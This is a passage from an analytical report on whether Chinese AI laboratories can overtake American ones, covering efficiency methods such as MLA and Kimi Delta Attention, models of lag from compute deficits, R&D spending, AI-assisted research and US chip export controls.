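The other layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because a new token cannot use the compressed entry of its own unfinished group.

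DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although V4-Pro is larger. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. Some of this efficiency comes from coarser number formats, since storing most of the cache with 8 bits per number instead of 16 nearly halves its size, whatever the attention method.

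Moonshot took another approach with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each KDA head keeps one fixed-size matrix of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a cache that grows with each token. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 KDA layers among the 93 in K3, so only about a quarter of the layers need a growing cache.

Moonshot claims on its product site, Kimi (2026), that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That would be a large gain, but the figure is the company's own and includes gains from better data and training recipes as well as the new architecture.

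Moonshot has since adopted part of DeepSeek's approach. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the 24 layers without KDA. DeepSeek had published this selection method in 2025 and built it into V4. For each new token, an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash also combines KDA with attention methods from DeepSeek, according to Raschka.

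### What came from elsewhere

Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more compute and data, gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger models before anyone had built them. Chinese laboratories adopted all three after others had shown they worked.

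Tang Jie's account in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) suggests how quickly Chinese teams followed ChatGPT. Zhipu was among the first of them to build a chatbot, but about a dozen large models were already on the market when it launched, around August or September 2023. ChatGPT may even have determined DeepSeek's choice of field. An unnamed source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that the company had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. This account fits the order of events, but it comes from only one person.

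DeepSeek seems to have needed much less compute for its reasoning model R1 than OpenAI did for o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1 and guesses ten times that for o1. But when R1 came out, people already knew that such a model was possible.

Most of the original Chinese methods also start from somebody else's idea, as most research does.

| Chinese work | What it builds on | What was new |
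|---|---|---|
| MLA | Attention with shared keys and values | Storing a compressed list that all heads can use |
| GRPO | PPO, published in 2017 | A group average in place of the value model |
| MuonClip | Muon, published in 2024 | Stable training at a trillion parameters |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's o1 | A reasoning model with published weights |
| Expert layers in K3 | A design also found in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Stable training with 16 of 896 experts active |

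The last row concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. K3's version compresses the data going into the experts. Raschka compares this to the compression in MLA.

### Does Chinese research open new directions?

AI Under Heaven argues, as many people in the field do, that Chinese laboratories lead the world in making models efficient but mostly use this research to build products that imitate American ones. Tang Jie has likewise argued that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised models without developing their underlying principles. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng warned in July 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming reportedly gave a similar reason for banning distillation.

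The methods described above largely support the claim, because MLA, GRPO, MuonClip and the new attention designs all let a laboratory do more with the same hardware. There are some modest counterexamples.

*DeepSeekMath* came out in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, and it had the algorithm it later used to train R1. This was close to the approach behind o1, but DeepSeek did not yet have a reasoning model of that kind, because its experiment limited answers to 1,024 tokens.

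Some Chinese research also aims to make models better rather than cheaper. A network normally passes each layer's input on alongside its output, so that information survives through many layers. An earlier method, Hyper-Connections, widened this path into several parallel streams and mixed them at each layer, but training deep networks this way often became unstable. DeepSeek's version requires the mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one. Mixing therefore averages the streams and cannot amplify them, however many layers there are.

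Moonshot's Attention Residuals solve a related problem differently. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains that each layer can draw more on some earlier layers than on others, instead of adding them all together. Raschka reports that this raises the cost of training by about 4 percent and the cost of running the model by about 2 percent, and brings a small but consistent improvement. Neither method has changed the pace of the field as reasoning models did.

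Work on efficiency can also open new directions. Google's researchers presented the Transformer partly as a faster way to train translation systems, and its efficiency later made very large models practical. DeepSeek similarly argues that V4's efficient processing of a million tokens allows longer reasoning and longer tasks, and perhaps models that learn while in use. DeepSeek may be right, but so far V4 has not put it ahead. The company itself estimated that V4's reasoning trailed the best American models by three to six months.

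Progress in pretraining matters less than it did, but the published Chinese methods also help with later stages of training. Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while the share for training after pretraining rose from 5 to 55 percent. Attention methods that need less compute help in these later stages too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. Moonshot ran K3's agent training in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer. Qian thinks Chinese companies are weaker in the data for this stage, and they still buy specialised training data.

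The reason Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency matters for a forecast. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compression and more efficient adaptation of models after the American export controls of October 2022. The timing suggests a response to scarce chips, but interest in efficiency could have grown for other reasons. Lin Junyang gave a similar explanation at the Beijing summit, arguing that Chinese companies use nearly all their compute to deliver current products, while OpenAI can devote a great deal to the next generation of research.

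Yao Shunyu, on the same panel, put more weight on culture. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said that a preference for certainty leaves unproven areas such as long-term memory with far less investment. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next paradigm. If Lin is right, more chips would soon produce more original research. Yao's explanation implies a slower change, although Tang and Lin both thought that younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks.

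China has not produced a new direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there have been so few. Epoch AI's list has three entries from two companies. Anthropic is not on it, yet an Anthropic model held the highest ECI score in November 2026. Some of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, but the company took up reasoning models after o1, as DeepSeek did. A laboratory can therefore lead without inventing the paradigm it works in, provided it executes well and has plenty of compute. A laboratory with much less compute has a greater need for a discovery that its rivals lack.

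### Where the researchers work

Many of the people who might make such a discovery grew up in China and work in the United States. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, so at most 13 had returned to China.

Researchers who return to China can have a large effect. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, came back from the United States, as did Tencent's Yao. But two famous cases don't establish a trend, and Qian argues that more researchers still move from China to America than the other way. American laboratories offer more compute for testing ideas and more direct exposure to frontier research.

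American laboratories also pay more. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Epoch AI finds a smaller difference for junior researchers, who earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are still around twice as high. Both estimates could be right if the difference grows with seniority, which seems plausible given what American companies pay to poach well-known researchers.

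DeepSeek's staff, however, were largely trained in China. The finding that 87 of 100 stayed in America covers people who had already moved there by 2019, so it leaves out everyone who studied in China and never left. DeepSeek's results show that such researchers can do original work, even in a small organisation. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. A small staff may be enough to invent something like GRPO, but it is a bigger handicap in the search for a new paradigm, which normally requires a laboratory to pursue many uncertain ideas at once.

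Qian concludes that talent matters little to whether China could overtake the United States during a deliberate American slowdown. Talent matters more over five years, because a new generation of Chinese graduates will enter the laboratories in that time. Where they choose to work may depend on how freely they can experiment in China, and therefore on how much compute Chinese laboratories have.

### Why a published discovery rarely gives a lead

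A discovery keeps a laboratory ahead only until its rivals can use it. They have to learn the method, get it to work in their own systems and train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long the training run alone might take. In that case, a laboratory could stay first for six months with a single model only if its rivals needed about three more months to understand and test the method.

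Keeping a method secret can delay rivals by about that long, but not reliably. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, academics with limited information needed seven months to build something similar. Their system scored about 80 on a standard accuracy test, against 90 for the original. Reasoning models spread faster. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement of OpenAI's o1.

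Chinese laboratories usually give up this time voluntarily. Moonshot published KDA in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, in 2025, so rivals could study the method months before K3 used it. It released K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Releasing weights also makes a model's architecture public, because users need it to run the model, but a developer can still keep the training methods and data to itself. Moonshot followed the launch with a 47-page technical report and, as codepointer notes, published the code for its attention method, for communication between chips and for the virtual machines used in agent training.

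Others have picked up such methods quickly. By February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* offered a way to fit MLA to any Transformer model. In September 2026, researchers with European and Swiss funding published *Complex KDA*, which attempts to extend Moonshot's method. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often refer to Chinese open models in their papers, but that American patents hardly mention them. They suspect that companies leave the models out of patents for legal reasons, and that the models' true commercial influence is larger. Outsiders do not know whether the newest GPT or Claude models use Chinese methods, but nothing prevents the companies from using them.

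Copying a technique does take skill, even with a full description. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model, says that QK-Clip caused problems in early experiments. Several attention heads shared a key matrix, and the clipping shrank its weights faster than training could restore them, until they had almost vanished. The software trouble with MLA is another example. Such problems can delay a rival by weeks or months, but a large laboratory with spare compute can test many fixes at once.

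A rival with more compute also gains more in absolute terms when it copies an efficiency improvement. If a method doubles the productivity of everyone's chips, a laboratory that had ten times the compute of another keeps its tenfold advantage. American laboratories can read what Moonshot and DeepSeek publish, but Chinese laboratories have to reconstruct the methods that OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

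Publishing has advantages that partly make up for this. Chinese laboratories learn from one another: DeepSeek builds on Moonshot's work with the Muon optimizer, and Moonshot uses DeepSeek's attention mechanism. Outside developers also improve the models. Jin and colleagues found that the best adapted versions of open-weight models often match or beat the originals, but that the benefit shrinks as models get larger, so this helps least with the large models that matter most at the frontier. Shared research helps the laboratories catch up as a group, but one of them would have to keep some of its findings private to take the lead.

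Alibaba's closed flagship and DeepSeek's new release policy show that Chinese companies are willing to withhold weights. Withholding methods as well would be a bigger step, and would cut a laboratory off from some outside help. Researchers would still talk, draw conclusions from a rival's product and take what they know to new jobs, including at American laboratories.

A laboratory could also publish everything and stay ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals can adopt them. DeepSeek's work on attention shows that this would be hard. It introduced MLA in 2024, sparse attention in 2025 and the compressed version in 2026, which is about one major design a year, and its rivals need only months to adopt each one.

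## Whether better research can make up for less compute

A laboratory with less compute than its rival can match it if its methods get more out of each chip. Whether better methods are enough depends on the size of the deficit and how quickly rivals copy them. Rough published estimates suggest that one very large discovery could overcome a fourfold compute deficit, while a tenfold deficit would take a bigger discovery than reasoning models.

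### From a deficit in compute to a lag in months

Researchers measure improvements in methods by the compute they save. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, a laboratory that adopts it can do what used to take three times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains that effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

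Suppose two laboratories use the same methods, and the effective compute of each grows g-fold a year, but one has R times less compute than the other. At time t the leader's effective compute is proportional to gᵗ and the follower's to gᵗ/R. The follower has reached the level the leader had L years earlier when

gᵗ / R = gᵗ⁻ᴸ

which gives a lag in years of

L = ln R / ln g

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both parts of g. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The usual estimate for efficiency is a threefold gain each year, from Ho and colleagues (2024). With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold, g is 15. A fourfold deficit then means a lag of about 6 months, a tenfold deficit about 10 months and a 16-fold deficit about 12 months. The lag depends on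 the logarithm of the deficit, so going from a fourfold to a 16-fold deficit only doubles it.

Efficiency is by far the less certain part. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that it grew about fourfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists his guess alongside two estimates of about threefold. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, and with updated data its 95 percent range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. The table shows how the rate of efficiency growth affects the lag if compute grows fivefold a year.

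| Yearly gain in efficiency | g | Lag with a 4-fold deficit (months) | With a 10-fold deficit | With a 16-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 17 | 21 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 50-fold | 250 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The same deficit means a shorter lag when the field moves faster. If compute stopped growing on both sides and efficiency still rose threefold a year, a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of 25 months.

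Most broad measurements put the Chinese lag at five to eight months. If g is 15, that corresponds to a three- to sixfold deficit in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so the typical Chinese gap of 8 points corresponds to a deficit of about 3.4-fold. If Chinese laboratories really have a tenth of the compute, they are making up a factor of two or three through better methods, distillation or models tuned to the tests. If g is 50, however, a tenfold deficit alone would produce a seven-month lag, so they need not be making up any of it.

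The index itself implies a lower g. It has risen by 14 points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 15 points, so effective compute has grown about ninefold a year. But the 15-point figure comes from comparing many models, and those with more compute often have better methods too. Some of the 15 points are probably due to the methods, which would make the true g higher than nine.

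The formula holds only if both sides get new methods at the same moment. If the follower adopts each one six months late and efficiency triples every year, its deficit is 1.7 times as large, and the lag for a tenfold deficit rises from 10 months to nearly 13.

### What it takes to overtake

The formula never gives a negative lag for a laboratory with less compute, since sharing methods can't put it ahead. To overtake, it needs methods that its rivals lack. Let k be its advantage in efficiency. Its effective compute is then k/R times the leader's, and it moves ahead when

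k > R

As rivals copy the methods, k falls back towards 1. To lead for six months, the laboratory has to keep k above R throughout, while both sides continue to grow. If it released one model and then nothing for six months, that model would need a k above R × √g to stay ahead, or about 39 if the deficit is tenfold and g is 15.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute made a discovery that large, and no one else had it, the laboratory would have 2.5 times the leader's effective compute and be about four months ahead. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would only draw level. Once the leader copied the method, the laboratory would be as far behind as before.

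The same condition explains why, of the three routes that Epoch AI describes, only finding better methods can produce a lead. Replicating a rival's methods raises k to at most 1. Training on a rival's outputs reduces the compute needed to approach the rival's level, so it looks like a high k in the data, but the saving shrinks as the follower gets closer to the rival's model.

Epoch AI considers whether each of the three routes helps the laboratory with less compute more than its rival. It sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to make discoveries faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely. Each laboratory can copy the other, and the effects that economists find are modest: when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is not a measure of model quality, but the finding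 gives no reason to expect an effect large enough to offset a tenfold deficit in compute. Distillation does favour the follower, perhaps by a factor of several. Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold deficit, but does not rule out that they could.

### The deficit is larger in experiments than in final runs

A laboratory that wants to find its own methods has to pay for experiments. Companies rarely disclose what these cost, but MiniMax and Zhipu had to report their spending on R&D compute before they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the cost of training the models that the two companies released. It then compares the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

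| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the speed that laboratories achieve in practice on an Nvidia H800 chip, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The estimates have wide margins of error. Excluding its Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. The shares also refer to money rather than computation, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

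On these figures, OpenAI outspent Zhipu 18-fold on final runs and 24-fold on everything else, and it outspent MiniMax 15-fold and 41-fold. The gap in spending on final runs determines how far a copier lags, while the gap in spending on experiments limits how much a laboratory can discover by itself. So the two Chinese companies were worse placed to lead by research than to follow, at least if money spent on experiments produces discoveries at the same rate everywhere.

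With g at 15, the formula gives a lag of 13 months for an 18-fold compute deficit, but broad tests put Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, only six to eight months behind. Zhipu may have narrowed its deficit since 2025, or learned from others in ways the formula doesn't include.

A company that could learn everything it needed from its rivals would use almost all its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this a little, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, but even followers evidently have to experiment a great deal. Both Chinese companies in the comparison are start-ups, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance have much larger businesses to pay for research.

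### What the statistics attribute to compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contributions of compute and methods. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their regression has the form

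ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the company effect captures what one developer does better than others, and the remainder belongs to the single model. They found that b is 0.79. Any other effect can therefore be expressed as a multiple of compute: an effect of size d is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10 to the power d/b. Shared progress came to 0.69 over the whole period, or a factor of 7.5.

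Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last nine months was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose by 2.5 between them on the equation's scale. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to it.

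This is good evidence about what drove progress over two years, but weaker evidence about a contest between two laboratories at the same date. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, by the paper's estimate, and so large a difference makes other factors look small. A tenfold difference in compute between rivals is worth only 0.79 on this scale. The unexplained part of performance varies by more than that among models from the same company. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which is worth about 1.3. A good model from a laboratory with less compute can therefore beat an average model from a laboratory with more, though beating that laboratory's best model is harder. Part of the variation also comes from specialised models and errors in the data.

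The company effects do not suggest that Chinese developers are more efficient in general. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. The published coefficients imply factors of about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI, but the margins of error are so wide that the order means little. These effects also measure more than research, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of stronger models as teachers among a company's techniques. Microsoft's small Phi models, for instance, are well known for being trained on synthetic data, which is text written by other models.

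The study's main analysis leaves out reasoning models because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use when answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. The training compute figures for closed models are guesses by outsiders, but the result for the frontier holds when those models are left out.

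### Methods that work better at scale

So far we have treated k as fixed, which assumes that a method saves the same share of compute in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions each saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every size tested. The savings also overlapped, so the tested changes together made the smallest models 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would give.

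The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the network design that came before it, grew with scale. It needed 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the saving by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 3,360-fold.

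A laboratory with little compute can read about such a method and still gain less from it than its rivals do. In the extreme case, all the measured efficiency gains come from applying known methods at a larger scale. The laboratory then gets those gains only as its own compute grows, and the first row of the lag table applies, where a tenfold compute deficit means a lag of 17 months instead of 10.

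Scale also matters for finding methods. Researchers can probably compare optimisers on tiny models, because the gain from a better optimiser hardly changes with model size. But small trials can undervalue a method like the Transformer, or make a method look promising that fails at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, remarked that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of filtering training data, which according to one study improves small models but holds back those trained with enough compute.

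Forethought concludes that more compute partly replaces good judgement in research, because at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM too clearly for anyone to overlook. It also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale by counting the switch to mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Other studies put that gain at 7-fold or 20-fold for larger training runs, and find that it keeps growing with scale.

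But the experiments behind this argument were very small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the results by four to five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Forethought finds only suggestive evidence for reinforcement learning. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, and small models stop improving sooner.

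Data may therefore be the best opportunity for a laboratory with little compute. Designing a good set of training tasks takes skilled people and time, and the gain may depend less on model size.

### The case for the laboratory with less

A laboratory short of chips has a reason to look for savings that rivals with more chips can ignore. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a slower version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on the faster H100 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Not all of the saving came from Chinese discoveries, since Meta could have built a mixture-of-experts model too. Epoch AI also notes that the most useful of DeepSeek's methods work best at scale, so a company with more chips would gain more from them.

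Having less compute may also make a laboratory more willing to take risks. A failed training run wastes more money when runs are more expensive, and Epoch AI suspects that this is why the richest laboratories keep to proven methods. A poorer laboratory might therefore try an unusual idea first. But a company with ten times the compute can also test ten unusual ideas at the poorer company's scale, if its managers allow it.

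Laboratories with plenty of compute have made the largest discoveries so far, but Epoch AI concedes that they may not have needed that compute to come up with the ideas. If large discoveries depend on a few people noticing something, a Chinese team could make the next one, but its compute would limit how soon it could confirm the idea at full scale and use it to build the best model.

To lead, a Chinese lab would need a discovery that is large compared with its compute deficit, and rivals would have to stay unaware of it or fail to reproduce it for six months. Both requirements get easier to meet as the deficit shrinks. With a fourfold deficit, a discovery half as valuable as reasoning models would put the lab ahead, but only by about a month, so a rival that copied even part of it would be ahead again.

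### When models do the research

All these estimates treat research as something people do with the help of compute. AI models now do part of it, which gives a laboratory with more chips another advantage, because it can run more of these models as well as more experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues gather evidence on how large the effect already is. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

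Both companies have an interest in reporting impressive figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a more concrete change at OpenAI, where contributors to the Codex programming tool merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later.

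A follower is at a disadvantage here twice over, since it has fewer chips to run models on and its models are weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe the supply of AI research labour as

N = K × Cᵞ

where K is the compute spent on running models, C is their capability and γ measures how far quality can replace quantity. If C is e to the power of the ECI score, older research implies that γ lies between 0.15 and 0.3. A laboratory whose models are 8 points behind would then need 3 to 11 times as much compute to get the same amount of research labour. With a tenth of the compute, it would have 33 to 110 times less. The γ estimate combines two separate studies of older models, so these factors give only an idea of the size of the problem.

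Research also requires experiments, and a shortage of compute to run them could limit what extra labour achieves. If ideas are plentiful and chips to test them are scarce, a thousand extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. A tight limit would slow the leader most, because it has the most AI labour to use, but the leader would keep its advantage in experiments.

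Whether a small difference between laboratories grows or fades depends on how strongly better models speed up the search for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates without any growth in staff or compute. The condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, and u is the proportional rise in research productivity per ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and u has to exceed 15 percent.

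The gain in engineers' productivity per point, u, is estimated to have been at most 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff believe, u is 9 percent, compounded with each point. The gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would make it 2 to 4 percent.

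The threshold is less certain than the comparison makes it seem. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent, which the high estimate of u already exceeds. But some measured efficiency gains come from scale instead of research, which lowers r and raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to keep rising and don't rule out that progress will soon become self-sustaining.

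In the simplest version of their model, the threshold also determines which of two laboratories with equal inputs improves faster. Below it, the one with worse methods does, and closes part of the gap, because each gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain harder. Above it, the one with better methods improves faster and pulls away. American laboratories would probably cross the threshold first because they have better models and more compute. The five years to December 2031 leave plenty of time for that, and a Chinese laboratory a few months behind at that point might then fall further behind even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same.

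Such a break could also be short. Models help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, which end when progress depends on problems that models cannot yet solve. A spurt would still matter for a lead that has to last only six months. The laboratory that automated its research first would be hard to catch during a spurt, and a Chinese company could be first only if it had already closed most of the gap.

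Even a large improvement in methods may not increase capability without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more training compute.

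## What export controls have done to China's supply of compute

American law largely determines how much compute Chinese laboratories can get. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese companies had access to compute equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips around the start of 2026. Roughly two-thirds of it came from American chips they had bought, smuggled or rented. Export controls have kept China far behind the United States in compute but have not cut off its supply. In November 2026 the American government acted against the largest remaining source, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

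### From the A100 to the H200

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, introduced controls on 7 October 2022 for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking machines (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Whether a chip needed a licence depended on its arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had about the same arithmetic speed as the restricted A100 and H100 but slower connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted these too.

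In October 2023, BIS issued a new rule based on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The rule covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance for their area (Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023)).

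Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. That put its TPP just below 2,400, where one of the rule's lower bands began. But the H20 could read its memory very quickly, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

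The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved the much stronger H200 in December, according to *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (Tom's Hardware). By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips. The American rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, limits shipments to China to half the number that go to customers in the United States and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment.

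Few H200s seem to have arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Beijing told companies to reserve Nvidia chips for their operations abroad, while the American rules require Chinese buyers to use them in China. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments highly uncertain.

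### The remote-access rule

The earlier rules restricted where chips could go, so Chinese companies rented time on chips in data centres elsewhere, mostly in Southeast Asia. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. For H100s, the limit works out as

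12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 B300s, would also exceed the limit. It applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, and centres that share work count as one.

A cluster just below the limit is still useful. With 757 H800s, DeepSeek could have completed V3's final training run in about five months. But V3 is two years old, and the five months do not include experiments. Small experiments are easier to spread over several unconnected data centres than a large training run, so the rule probably restricts final runs more than early research.

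Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also applies when an operator starts renting chips it already owns to Chinese customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese use.

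BIS now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because it considers these countries likely places for diversion. Shipments are exempt if the recipient has an American parent company and the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips of their own design manufactured abroad.

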